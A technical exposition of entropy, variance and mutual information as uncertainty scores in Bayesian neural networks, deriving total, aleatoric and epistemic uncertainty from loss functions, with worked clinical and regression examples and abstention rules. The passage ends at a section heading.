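# Entropy, variance and mutual information as uncertainty scores in Bayesian neural networks, and the loss functions behind them

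## Background: what a Bayesian neural network predicts and which scores are read from it

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of one fixed value for each. Where an ordinary network makes one prediction for an input, it makes many, one for each plausible setting of the weights, and averages them. Practitioners summarize the result with one or two numbers per input, using entropy, variance or mutual information. They use these numbers to decide which cases to pass to a person, which inputs to have labelled next, and which inputs look unlike the training data.

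### What a single network outputs

Most networks already output some kind of distribution. A classifier's last layer computes one real number per class, f₁ to f_K, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by dividing each exp(f_k) by the sum of all K exponentials. For a photo, the output might be 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat. Training adjusts the weights θ to give high probability to the labels in the data, usually by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log of the probability given to the observed label.

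Regression, where the target is a real number, takes an extra step. The usual regression network outputs a single value and training minimises its squared error, which leaves no indication of how far off the value may be. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, instead give the network two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and treat them as a Gaussian (a bell curve) over the target y. Up to a constant, the loss on one example is then

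(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) points out that learning the variance requires no variance labels. Increasing σ² shrinks the first term of the loss, which helps most where errors are large, but it increases the second term whatever the error. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error at inputs like x.

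All of this describes how outcomes vary under one setting of the weights and ignores other settings that would have fitted the training data about as well. The doctoral thesis *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Gal, 2016) gives the example of a website that identifies dog breeds and receives a photo of a cat. The softmax probabilities over dog breeds must still sum to one, and nearly all of the probability can fall on one breed. Gal also sketches a two-class case where the network assigns probability 1 to a class at a point far from any training data, because the one function it learned happens to be large there.

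### From one set of weights to a posterior

The Bayesian remedy is to keep all the plausible settings. It starts with a prior p(θ), a distribution over weights before any data, for instance a standard Gaussian on each weight. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data D:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The left-hand side is the posterior. It gives high probability to weights that explain the data well and that the prior did not already rule out. To predict at an input x, one averages the individual networks' predictions with the posterior probabilities as weights:

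p̄(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

This average, p̄, is the predictive distribution.

Averaging the networks' predictions hides how much they disagree. Suppose every plausible network gives a photo probability 0.5 of showing a dog, or that half of them give probability 1 and the other half give 0. The predictive distribution gives "dog" probability 0.5 in both cases, even though the networks agree only in the first. Distinguishing the two cases requires the second-order distribution, which Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, define as a probability distribution over probability distributions. With two classes, it is a distribution over one number between 0 and 1, the probability of "dog". The predictive distribution is its mean. The weights θ affect the second-order distribution at x only through the network's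 output there, so two very different settings of θ that produce the same output at x are equivalent at x.

The denominator in Bayes' rule, p(D), requires an integral over every possible setting of what may be millions of weights. Nobody can compute it for a deep network, so in practice people approximate the posterior with a handful of samples. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, and Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed how to interpret it as approximate Bayesian inference. Monte Carlo dropout also switches off random units at prediction time, so each pass through the network gives a slightly different answer. A deep ensemble consists of several networks that start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend using five networks. They proposed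 the method as an alternative to Bayesian networks, although many people now treat the members as if they were posterior samples. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the weights of one trained network, using a second-order expansion of the loss there. The software library described in *laplax* (2025) draws S sets of weights from that Gaussian to get S predictions. According to *Laplace Redux* (2021), some versions can be applied to off-the-shelf networks after training with very little extra computation.

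Each of these methods produces M sets of weights and M predictions per input. M is often small. Wimmer and colleagues put it at five to ten for ensembles, because each member requires a full training run, and that is few enough for sampling error to matter.

### Variance, entropy and divergence

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. If five networks estimate the distance to a wall as 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 metres, the variance of their estimates is 0.02 square metres. A yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0, with probability p of being 1, has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 0.7.

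Shannon entropy measures how spread out a distribution over classes is:

H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k.

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. For two classes, the maximum is 1 bit. A 0.7/0.3 split has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so by this measure it is nearly as uncertain as a fair coin. For real-valued outcomes, an integral replaces the sum, and the result, called differential entropy, can be negative.

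The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) compares two distributions:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p_k log₂(p_k / q_k).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q is the average extra penalty, in bits, for predicting with q when outcomes follow p. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If p is (0.9, 0.1) and q is (0.7, 0.3), the divergence is 0.17 bits. Swapping p and q gives 0.22 bits, so the divergence is not symmetric and is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

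### The recipe

Suppose five sampled networks look at one photo and give "dog" the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Each number takes one forward pass, that is, one run of the input through the network. The average is 0.7. From here the standard calculation is short:

| Score | Calculation | Value for this photo | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average | H(p̄) | 0.88 bits | total |
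| Average of the entropies | (1/M) Σ H(p_m) | 0.81 bits | aleatoric |
| Mutual information | first row minus second row | 0.07 bits | epistemic |
| Variance of the means | (1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)² | 0.02 | epistemic |

Here p_m is the prediction of network m. In the last row, it is the network's probability of "dog", which is also its predicted mean when "dog" is coded as 1 and any other outcome as 0.

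The mutual information is never negative, because the entropy of an average of distributions is at least the average of their entropies. It also equals the average KL divergence from each network's prediction to p̄. For the five networks, these divergences are 0.17, 0.04, 0, 0.03 and 0.13 bits, and their mean is again 0.07. It is probably most helpful to picture the score as the average penalty for predicting p̄ when one of the networks is right.

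Run the recipe on the two cases from earlier and it separates them. When every network gives 0.5, the entropy of the average is 1 bit, the average entropy is 1 bit, and the mutual information is zero. When half give 1 and half give 0, the entropy of the average is still 1 bit but each network's own entropy is zero, so the mutual information is the whole bit. (Readers who check this against Gal, where both examples appear, will find 0.5 for the entropy. That figure is loose: in bits the answer is 1.)

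For regression, the same M passes give M means and M variances. By the law of total variance, the variance of the predictive distribution is the variance of the means plus the average of the variances. Suppose the networks' own noise variances average 0.09 for the five distance estimates above. The total is 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11 square metres, with 0.02 labelled epistemic and 0.09 aleatoric. Kendall and Gal use this sum.

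Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, list two other scores. The variation ratio is one minus the largest probability in p̄ (0.3 for the photo). The second score, which they call "ad-hoc", is the standard deviation of each class's probability across networks, averaged over classes (0.14). But the entropy scores became standard. In *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, Borras, Wu and colleagues (2025) compress Bayesian networks to four bits per weight parameter. They present the entropy scores as standard background and then check that compression leaves them intact.

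### What the labels mean

Informally, aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the thing being predicted, such as sensor blur or the randomness of a coin toss, and it remains however much data one collects. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which model is right, and more data would remove it. Total uncertainty is meant to combine the two.

Kendall and Gal illustrate the distinction with street scenes, where a network must assign every pixel to a category such as road or footpath. Their aleatoric score is high along the edges of objects and for things far from the camera. Their epistemic score is high for pixels that are hard to interpret. In one example, the network misses a footpath, and the epistemic score rises there but the aleatoric score does not. Borras and colleagues use test images designed to produce one kind of uncertainty or the other. Handwritten digits that resemble two numerals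 at once should get a high average entropy and almost no mutual information, while pictures of clothing, shown to a network trained only on digits, should get the reverse.

Some people say "reducible" and "irreducible" instead. Gal avoids those words because a more precise instrument also reduces measurement noise. That seems right, and it means the border between the two labels depends on what one holds fixed.

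### Where the scores came from

The formula for mutual information is much older than its label. In 1956, building on Shannon's work, the statistician Lindley published a paper in *The Annals of Mathematical Statistics* that introduced a measure of the information an experiment provides about an unknown parameter. The measure was for designing experiments meant "to gain knowledge about the world" rather than to reach a decision.

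Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, took up the same idea for active learning, where an algorithm chooses which inputs a person should label. They wanted the input whose label would, on average, most reduce the entropy of the posterior over parameters. Computed directly, this means updating the posterior once for every candidate input and every label it might receive, and then estimating entropies in a space with a great many dimensions. Their way out was to notice that the expected reduction is a mutual information, and that mutual information is symmetric. What the label reveals about the parameters equals what the parameters reveal about the label:

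H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | y, x, D] = H[y | x, D] − E_θ H[y | x, θ].

The right-hand side, which is the third row of the table, involves only entropies of predictions and the current posterior. Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) and applied it to Gaussian processes, which put a distribution directly on functions, without a neural network. They derived it to choose data, not to label a prediction's uncertainty as ignorance or noise.

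Gal brought the score to deep networks in 2016, estimating it from repeated dropout passes and presenting it alongside predictive entropy and the variation ratio as a summary of uncertainty. Gal and colleagues then used it to select images for labelling. Kendall and Gal did much to popularise the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", but used them loosely. In their account of epistemic uncertainty, they summarise a classifier's uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged probabilities, now called "total" uncertainty, and a regression network's uncertainty by the full predictive variance, including the noise term.

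In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018) decompose uncertainty in two ways, by entropy and by variance, and use the same three labels for both. They also note that the epistemic part of the entropy decomposition is the quantity that information-based active learning was already maximising. Wimmer and colleagues point out that Houlsby and colleagues were interested in uncertainty about the parameters, whereas later authors use the same quantity to describe uncertainty about the outcome.

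Each label therefore has two formulas, one with a logarithm and one with a square, and the ideas of noise and ignorance give no reason to prefer either. The only objection Depeweg and colleagues raise to variance is that its units are squared, which they fix by taking a square root. The subtraction doesn't settle the choice either, because it also works for other measures of spread, such as the variation ratio. For the five networks and the photo, the variation ratio of the average prediction is 0.3 and the average of the five variation ratios is also 0.3, so the "epistemic" remainder is zero. The same five predictions gave remainders of 0.07 bits with entropy and 0.02 with variance. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) find density-based, information-based and variance-based definitions of epistemic uncertainty in the literature, and argue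 that the choice stops being arbitrary once someone states what the prediction is for and how mistakes are penalized. Why, then, should total uncertainty be measured by entropy in one problem and variance in another, and what is left after the aleatoric part is subtracted?

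## Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty defined by a loss

Once we specify the possible decisions and the loss from each under each outcome, we can calculate total uncertainty and aleatoric uncertainty, the part that would remain if we knew the true weights.

### A decision and what it costs

Suppose a clinic uses five sampled networks to judge whether a patient has a disease. Treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1, not treating a sick one has a loss of 4, and correct decisions have no loss. Three of the networks give the disease probability 0.1, one gives 0.4 and one gives 0.6, so the average is 0.26. Under that average, treating has an expected loss of 0.74, the probability that the patient is healthy. Not treating has an expected loss of 4 × 0.26 = 1.04, so the clinic should treat the patient.

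In general, let ℓ(a, y) be the loss of action a when the outcome is y. The word "action" covers a treatment, a numerical estimate, a class label, or a whole probability distribution that the system reports. The expected loss of a under a distribution p is

L(p, a) = Σ_y p(y) ℓ(a, y),

with an integral in place of the sum for real-valued outcomes. The Bayes-optimal action under p, written a*(p), is the one with the smallest expected loss. The term is easy to over-read. As *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* stresses, it implies nothing about whether p matches reality, and an action that is Bayes-optimal under bad beliefs can be a bad action.

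### Three expected losses

At any input, a*(p̄) is the best action given the full posterior, and a*(p_θ) is the best action if θ were known to be the true weights. Here p_θ is short for p(y | x, θ).

Total uncertainty is the expected loss of acting on the average:

T = L(p̄, a*(p̄)).

Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain if someone revealed the weights before the decision. They could turn out to be any of the plausible ones, so A is an average over the posterior, denoted 𝔼_θ:

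A = 𝔼_θ[ L(p_θ, a*(p_θ)) ].

The regret at θ is the extra expected loss, under p_θ, of having acted on the average. Epistemic uncertainty is the posterior average of the regret:

E = 𝔼_θ[ L(p_θ, a*(p̄)) − L(p_θ, a*(p_θ)) ].

For the clinic, a*(p̄) is to treat, and the numbers are:

| Network's probability of disease | Best action under that network | Expected loss of the best action | Expected loss of treating | Regret |
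|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (three networks) | wait | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | treat | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.6 | treat | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average over all five | | A = 0.44 | T = 0.74 | E = 0.30 |

All of the epistemic uncertainty comes from the three networks whose predictions make waiting the best choice. The networks at 0.4 and 0.6 also differ from the average, but their predictions lead to the same treatment as the average does, so following the average adds no expected loss.

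### Why T = A + E, and why E is never negative

The last row of the table adds up, and it would for any loss. Start by holding one action a fixed. L(p, a) is a sum of losses weighted by probabilities, so it makes no difference whether one averages the distributions first or the expected losses first:

L(p̄, a) = 𝔼_θ[ L(p_θ, a) ].

We can replace a with a*(p̄) because a*(p̄) does not vary with θ. The left-hand side then becomes T, so T = 𝔼_θ[ L(p_θ, a*(p̄)) ]. Subtracting A inside the average leaves the definition of E, so T = A + E.

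The action a*(p_θ) minimizes expected loss under p_θ over all available actions, so a*(p̄) cannot have a smaller expected loss under p_θ. Every regret is therefore zero or positive, and so is their average.

The argument requires only that the expected losses are finite, that the same actions are available with and without knowledge of θ, and that p̄ is the average of the same p_θ that appear in A. It holds exactly even for five samples.

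It does require the system to act on the average. Suppose the clinic trains all five networks but deploys only one, which gives 0.1. The clinic then waits, with an expected loss over the five networks of 1.04 and an expected regret of 1.04 − 0.44 = 0.60, which is twice E. A score computed from an ensemble will understate the expected regret of a system whose predictions are worse than the ensemble's.

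### Epistemic uncertainty as a Jensen gap

T and A apply the same operation to different distributions. Let H(p) = L(p, a*(p)) be the smallest expected loss attainable under p. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, call H the generalized entropy, or uncertainty function, of the loss. Then T is H(p̄), A is the average of H(p_θ), and

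E = H(p̄) − 𝔼_θ[ H(p_θ) ].

For the clinic, H(p) is the smaller of 1 − p and 4p, where p is the probability of disease. It rises linearly from 0 at p = 0 to a peak of 0.8 at p = 0.2, where treating and waiting are equally good, then falls linearly to 0 at p = 1.

Every generalized entropy H is concave, like the one plotted, because each action's expected loss is a straight line as a function of p and H is the lowest of those lines at each point. Jensen's inequality states that the value of a concave function at an average is at least the average of its values, which gives a second proof that E ≥ 0. E is the difference between these two values, called the Jensen gap. The plot also shows the individual regrets. The line for a*(p̄) touches H at p̄ and never falls below it, and the regret at θ is the height of that line above H at p_θ.

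Most papers state these results for proper scoring rules, which makes the results look narrower than they are. A scoring rule assigns a loss S(y, q) to a forecaster who reports the distribution q when y happens, and it is proper if reporting one's actual belief minimises the expected loss. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, show that virtually any decision problem produces one. The score S(y, q) is the loss from taking a*(q), the optimal action under q, when y happens. A forecaster who believes p but reports q then has expected loss L(p, a*(q)), which cannot be less than L(p, a*(p)), so the rule is proper. The clinic's loss function becomes a proper scoring rule in this way, with the same H as before. Squared error gives an H equal to the variance, and log loss gives Shannon entropy, which is why both appear in the literature as "total uncertainty".

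The meaning of a zero score for E depends on whether the rule is strictly proper. Under a strictly proper rule, any report other than the true belief has a higher expected loss. H is then strictly concave, and E is zero only when all the plausible networks make the same prediction at the input. The clinic's rule is proper but not strictly proper. If its five networks gave 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, every one of them would recommend treatment. T and A would both be 0.44 and E would be zero, even though the networks give very different probabilities. Zero is the right answer for someone who only has to choose between treating and waiting, but it is badly misleading for someone who wants to know whether the model has determined the probability of disease precisely.

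Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, note that spreading out a second-order distribution without changing its mean never lowers E. For example, moving the clinic's five predictions out to 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.8 keeps their average at 0.26 and T at 0.74, but lowers A to 0.14 and raises E to 0.60. This property gives no general ranking of two inputs whose average predictions differ, and in practice the averages differ for nearly all pairs of inputs.

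### What the true weights would be worth

If the clinic could learn which of the five networks is right before deciding, its expected loss would be 0.44 instead of 0.74. The difference, 0.30, is the epistemic uncertainty E. It measures how much learning the true weights would reduce the expected loss for this one decision.

The underlying ideas date from the early 1960s. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) treats the value of information together with opportunity loss, also called regret. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* traces the use of the smallest expected loss as a measure of uncertainty to DeGroot's *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments* (1962) and to work by Dawid in 1998. Dawid's version already contains the whole decomposition. In Dawid and Musio's restatement, the "dependence" of a variable X on a variable U is the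 generalized entropy of X minus the average generalized entropy of X once U is known. When X is the outcome and U is the weights, this dependence is E. Dawid and Musio also note that it is never negative and that, for a strictly proper scoring rule, it is zero only when X and U are independent.

If the oracle revealed the patient's actual condition instead of the right network, the clinic could avoid all loss, and the information would be worth the full 0.74. The economics paper *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) measures the uncertainty of a belief by how much worse off a decision-maker with that belief is than an omniscient one. This measure equals T if omniscience means knowing the outcome (and a fully informed choice has no loss), and E if it means knowing only the weights.

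More training data is a third kind of information, and for a Bayesian E is a ceiling on its value. Data that bear on the outcome only through the weights can at best identify the weights, so by the model's own reckoning no data set is worth more than E for the decision at this input. Many data sets are worth much less. If a new batch of records would move the clinic's average from 0.26 to either 0.22 or 0.30, the clinic would treat in both cases, and the batch would be worth nothing to it here. (*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* instead defines reducible uncertainty by letting actual new data accumulate without limit, and this can give a different number when the model's beliefs are off.)

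### The model's expected regret and the realized regret

Everything so far is a calculation inside the model. The patient, however, has some actual probability of disease, given what the network can observe, and the clinic's decision has an actual regret. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, keep the two apart by defining a realized counterpart for each quantity. With p* as the true distribution of outcomes at the input,

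T* = L(p*, a*(p̄)), A* = L(p*, a*(p*)), and E* = T* − A*.

E* is the realized regret, and E is the posterior's estimate of it.

In the clinic, the realized regret E* is 0.50 if the true probability is 0.1, and zero if it is 0.4 or 0.6. E is 0.30 in every case. It is an average, so it need not equal the realized regret under any of the five networks, and here it doesn't. E should therefore be judged over many inputs rather than a single one. A worse problem arises if the true probability lies outside the range that the networks cover. If it is 0.02, treating has an expected loss of 0.98 and waiting 0.08, so the realized regret is 0.90, well above the regret under any of the five networks.

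*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that if the model is meant to approximate the distribution that generates the evaluation data, then T is a Bayes estimator of the loss that its predictions will incur, and A is a Bayes estimator of the spread in the data. A Bayes estimator is the best guess under one's current beliefs. "Best" here assumes a squared penalty for errors, so the guess is the posterior mean. With an absolute penalty it would be the posterior median, and the clinic's estimate of its regret would be 0.50 instead of 0.30. Neither T nor A is guaranteed to be accurate, because both depend on the posterior being sensible.

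E matches the realized regret on average, over many repetitions, if the true weights are drawn from the prior and the data are generated as the model assumes. Given the data, the true weights are then a draw from the exact posterior. In real problems, these assumptions may not hold. Measuring how far off E is also requires more than an ordinary test set, which has a single label per input and so does not reveal p*.

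### When to abstain

Many systems can abstain from predicting and pass a case to someone else. In the classical theory, which goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow, the system incurs the ordinary loss when it predicts and a fixed loss ε when it abstains. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) replaces the ordinary loss with the difference between the system's loss and that of the best predictor with full knowledge of θ on the same case, and sets the loss for abstaining at δ. The difference is zero when the best predictor would have made the same prediction, even if that prediction turns out badly.

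The goal is to minimise the expected penalty over the joint distribution of true weights, training sets, inputs and outcomes. Franc and Paplham prove that an optimal rule predicts a*(p̄) when E ≤ δ and abstains when E > δ.

The proof deals separately with what to predict and when to predict. Fix the set of cases on which the system answers. The best predictor's loss on those cases does not depend on what the system predicts, so minimising the expected regret is the same as minimising the ordinary expected loss, and a*(p̄) does that. With the prediction settled, let S be 1 if the system answers at a given input and 0 if it abstains. Its expected charge, given the training data and the input, is

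S · E + (1 − S) · δ.

The system should choose the option with the smaller term, so it should answer when E is at most δ. If the penalty for predicting is the ordinary loss, T replaces E and ε replaces δ, and the same comparison gives a threshold on total uncertainty.

The two rules can lead to different referrals. The patient from before has T = 0.74 and E = 0.30. A second patient, to whom all five networks give probability 0.22, has T = 0.78 and E = 0. If the clinic can refer only one of them, it refers the second patient under the ordinary charge and the first under the regret charge.

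The appropriate charge depends on what happens after a referral. Suppose the patient is referred to a specialist who knows the true probability of disease for such patients, but not this patient's condition, and the referral adds a charge of δ. The expected loss is then δ + A for referring and T for treating, so referring is better exactly when E > δ. If the referral is instead for a laboratory test that settles the diagnosis, with a charge of ε, no other loss remains after the test, and referring is better when T > ε. In both cases the theorem gives the optimal rule for a stated charge, but not the charge a given clinic faces. It also gives E a use that anyone can check, which the informal label "ignorance" does not.

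### A simulation with cubic curves

Franc and Paplham also test the rule on simulated regression problems with squared loss. Each trial draws the coefficients of a cubic polynomial from a Gaussian prior centred on zero, with variance 1 for the intercept and 0.1 for the other three. Training inputs come from a standard normal distribution, and the targets are the cubic plus noise with variance 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)², which rises from 1.54 at x = −2 to 2.66 at x = 0 and 4.10 at x = 2. The experiment compares three predictors. The first two use the exact posterior and make the same predictions, and differ only in whether they abstain when E is high or when T is high. The third fits the cubic by maximum likelihood and abstains where the noise is high.

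Franc and Paplham compare them by plotting a regret-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the predictor answers, and the curve shows the average regret on those inputs as the threshold varies. A smaller area under the curve is better. They average the results over 3,000 trials for each of several training-set sizes.

Abstaining on E gives the smallest area at every training-set size. With few training examples, abstaining on T does almost as well, because most of T is then epistemic. As the training set grows, E shrinks while the noise stays the same, so T ranks the inputs in much the same order as the noise does. Abstaining on T then rejects inputs on the noisy right-hand side even where the fitted curve is close to the true one, and its results approach those of a predictor that abstains based on noise alone. The predictions are identical for T and E, so the difference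 in area between them comes only from which inputs are rejected. The maximum-likelihood predictor's area is harder to interpret, because the area also increases when the predictions are worse, as Paplhám and colleagues point out for measures of this kind.

This ranking was to be expected. The true curve is drawn from the same prior that the predictors use, the predictors know the noise variance at every input, and the posterior is exact. Under these conditions E is right on average, so the theorem already implies that abstaining on the highest values of E leaves the least expected regret at any coverage. The simulation shows how large the advantage is and how it changes with the amount of data. It is not evidence that the E of a neural network, computed from a few approximate samples, tracks actual regret. Franc and Paplham call it an initial validation and leave real tasks, which would need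 heavy approximations, to future work.

The cubic model's epistemic uncertainty can understate the realized regret if the true function is not cubic. This uncertainty at x is E = **x**ᵀΣ**x**, where **x** is the vector (1, x, x², x³) and Σ is the posterior covariance of the coefficients. With known noise, Σ depends on the prior, the noise variances and the training inputs, but not on the observed targets. E would therefore be the same for the same training inputs even if the true function were a rapidly oscillating sine wave. As the training set grew, E would shrink towards zero, but much of the realized regret would remain.

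## Squared loss: variance

Squared loss, the usual loss for regression, penalizes a numerical prediction a by (a − y)² when the outcome is y. Under this loss, total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are all computed from variances.

Take any distribution p with mean μ and variance σ². The expected loss of predicting a is

L(p, a) = σ² + (a − μ)².

The error a − y equals (a − μ) + (μ − y), where μ is the mean of y. When we square this sum and average over y, the cross term is zero, which leaves (a − μ)² plus the variance of y. Only (a − μ)² depends on the prediction a, and it is zero at a = μ. The best prediction is therefore the mean, and the smallest attainable expected loss is the variance.

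For a Bayesian neural network, let μ_θ and σ²_θ be the mean and variance of the outcome according to the network with weights θ. Let μ̄ be the posterior average of the means, which is also the mean of p̄. Then

T = the variance of p̄,

A = 𝔼_θ[σ²_θ],

E = 𝔼_θ[(μ_θ − μ̄)²] = Var_θ(μ_θ).

The regret at θ is the squared difference between the mean predicted by the network with parameters θ and the average mean. Of the five networks that estimate the distance to a wall, the one that estimates 4.8 metres has a regret of 0.04. The average regret over all five is 0.02.

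With these terms, T = A + E is the law of total variance, which holds for any two random variables as long as the variances are finite. Practitioners still use it as the default split for regression, as *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does. Deriving it from a loss also lets us compare E with the realized regret, which is the squared distance between μ̄ and the true mean. The square root of E therefore estimates the typical error in the predicted mean. For the wall, this estimate is 0.14 metres.

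E also depends on the noise. Suppose a model estimates one unknown mean from n measurements with known noise variance σ², starting from a very flat prior. Then A is σ² and E is σ²/n, so for the same amount of data, noisier outcomes leave more doubt about the mean. Evidential networks, which output the parameters of a second-order distribution in a single pass, relate E to A in this way by design. In *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), a paper on Earth system science, E is A divided by a learned "virtual observation count".

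With only a few networks, the formula for E tends to give too low a value. If M networks are independent draws from the posterior, the average squared distance of their predictions from their mean is, in expectation, (M − 1)/M times the posterior variance of μ_θ. Their mean also differs slightly from the posterior mean, so the expected regret of predicting with it is (M + 1)/M times that variance. With five networks the factors are 0.8 and 1.2, so the score is on average two-thirds of the regret. This ratio is the same at every input, so it matters when comparing E with A or with a penalty for abstaining, but not when only ranking inputs.

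### A straight line with uneven noise

Franc and Paplham illustrate the split with a linear regression that has exact formulas throughout. The inputs and the noise variance, v(x) = 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)², are the same as in their cubic simulation, but the true curve is the line 0.5x + 1. The model knows v(x) but has to learn the slope and the intercept, which have a Gaussian prior centred on zero with covariance Λ. After training, their posterior covariance is

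Σ = (XᵀV⁻¹X + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹,

where X has a row (xᵢ, 1) for each training input and V is the diagonal matrix of the noise variances. Writing **x** for the vector (x, 1), the three uncertainties are

A = v(x), E = **x**ᵀΣ**x**, T = **x**ᵀΣ**x** + v(x).

Expanding E gives the variance of the slope times x², plus twice the covariance times x, plus the variance of the intercept. This is a parabola in x, because a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the height of the line far from the data.

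Franc and Paplham plot a case with ten random training inputs. Using five inputs at x = −1 and five at x = 1 instead, with prior variances of 1 for the slope and intercept, makes the numbers easy to check. The slope and intercept then each have a posterior variance of 0.211, and their posterior covariance is 0.040.

| Input x | A (noise) | E (doubt about the line) | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.10 | 13.05 | 13.15 |
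| −4 | 0.74 | 3.26 | 4.00 |
| −2 | 1.54 | 0.89 | 2.43 |
| 0 | 2.66 | 0.21 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 4.10 | 1.21 | 5.31 |
| 4 | 5.86 | 3.90 | 9.76 |

The noise is smallest at x = −8 and grows in both directions. E is smallest near x = −0.2, among the training inputs, and grows towards both ends. Its minimum is a little left of centre because the outcomes on the left are less noisy and therefore more informative. The total is nearly all epistemic at x = −8 and nearly all noise at x = 0, while both parts are large at x = 4.

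More data lowers E but doesn't change A. With 500 examples at each of the two training inputs, E falls from 13.05 to 0.16 at x = −8 and from 0.21 to 0.003 at x = 0, and T falls by the same amounts.

The two columns also lead to different decisions about when to answer. A system that abstains when T exceeds 3 answers only between x = −3.0 and x = 0.2. One that abstains when E exceeds 1 answers between x = −2.1 and x = 1.8, a range that includes noisy inputs where the fitted line is still reliable.

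### Class probabilities and the Brier score

Squared loss needs numbers, and classes are not numbers. One could code three diseases as 1, 2 and 3 and take the variance, but the result would depend on the arbitrary numbering. The way around this is to give each class its own yes-or-no outcome, Y_k, which is 1 if the true class is k and 0 otherwise. The Brier score of a reported distribution q is then

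Σ_k (q_k − Y_k)².

Each term is a squared loss on an outcome with mean p_k and variance p_k(1 − p_k). The best report is therefore p itself, and the smallest attainable expected loss is

H(p) = Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k) = 1 − Σ_k p_k².

This is the Gini impurity used in decision trees, the probability that two independent draws from p belong to different classes. Total uncertainty is the Gini impurity of p̄, aleatoric uncertainty is the expected Gini impurity of an individual network's prediction, and epistemic uncertainty is the variance of each class's probability across networks, summed over classes.

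In the photo example, five networks gave "dog" probabilities from 0.9 to 0.5, and "cat" was the only alternative. T is 0.42, A is 0.38 and E is 0.04. E is twice the variance of the "dog" probability, which is 0.02, because any error in the probability of "dog" comes with an equally large error in the probability of "cat", and the Brier score adds the squared errors for both classes.

Papers use both conventions. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, score a single probability in the two-class case, so their epistemic term is at most 0.25. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of deep ensembles for forecasting El Niño, sums over K classes and gives a range from 0 to (K − 1)/K, which is 0.5 for two classes. With two classes, both conventions rank inputs in the same order, but a threshold from one paper will be off by a factor of two when applied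 to scores from the other.

The El Niño study also notes that the summed variance equals the networks' average Brier score minus the Brier score of their averaged prediction. If the photo shows a dog, the five networks average 0.22 and the averaged prediction scores 0.18. If it shows a cat, the figures are 1.02 and 0.98. The gain from averaging is 0.04 in both cases and would be the same even if all five networks were badly wrong, so measuring such a gain is no evidence that E matches the realized regret. The study pairs this epistemic score with the average entropy as its aleatoric score. The two scores come from different losses, and their sum is not the expected loss of any one prediction under either.

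Before adding anything up, one can look at the classes separately. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, define the three quantities for each label k:

T_k = p̄_k(1 − p̄_k), A_k = 𝔼_θ[p_k(1 − p_k)], E_k = Var_θ(p_k).

Suppose one network gives melanoma, lung cancer and lymphoma the probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The epistemic scores are 0 for melanoma and 0.1225 for each of the other two. A reader who sees only the sum, 0.245, can't tell that the networks agree about melanoma.

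Sale and colleagues show a similar pattern on a real scan. They trained an ensemble on images from a collection of 501 scans of patients with these three cancers and 513 scans without malignant lesions. For one patient with several tumours, the ensemble had negligible epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but high epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty about the other two cancers. They suggest asking experts to annotate more data for those two classes only. That seems sensible, but a single image can't show whether the extra labels would help.

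One can weight the terms of the Brier score when errors on some classes matter more. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) shows that, with three or more classes, the uniform distribution then no longer has the greatest weighted uncertainty. With weights of 1, 1 and 2, for example, the most uncertain distribution is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4).

### Networks with equal means

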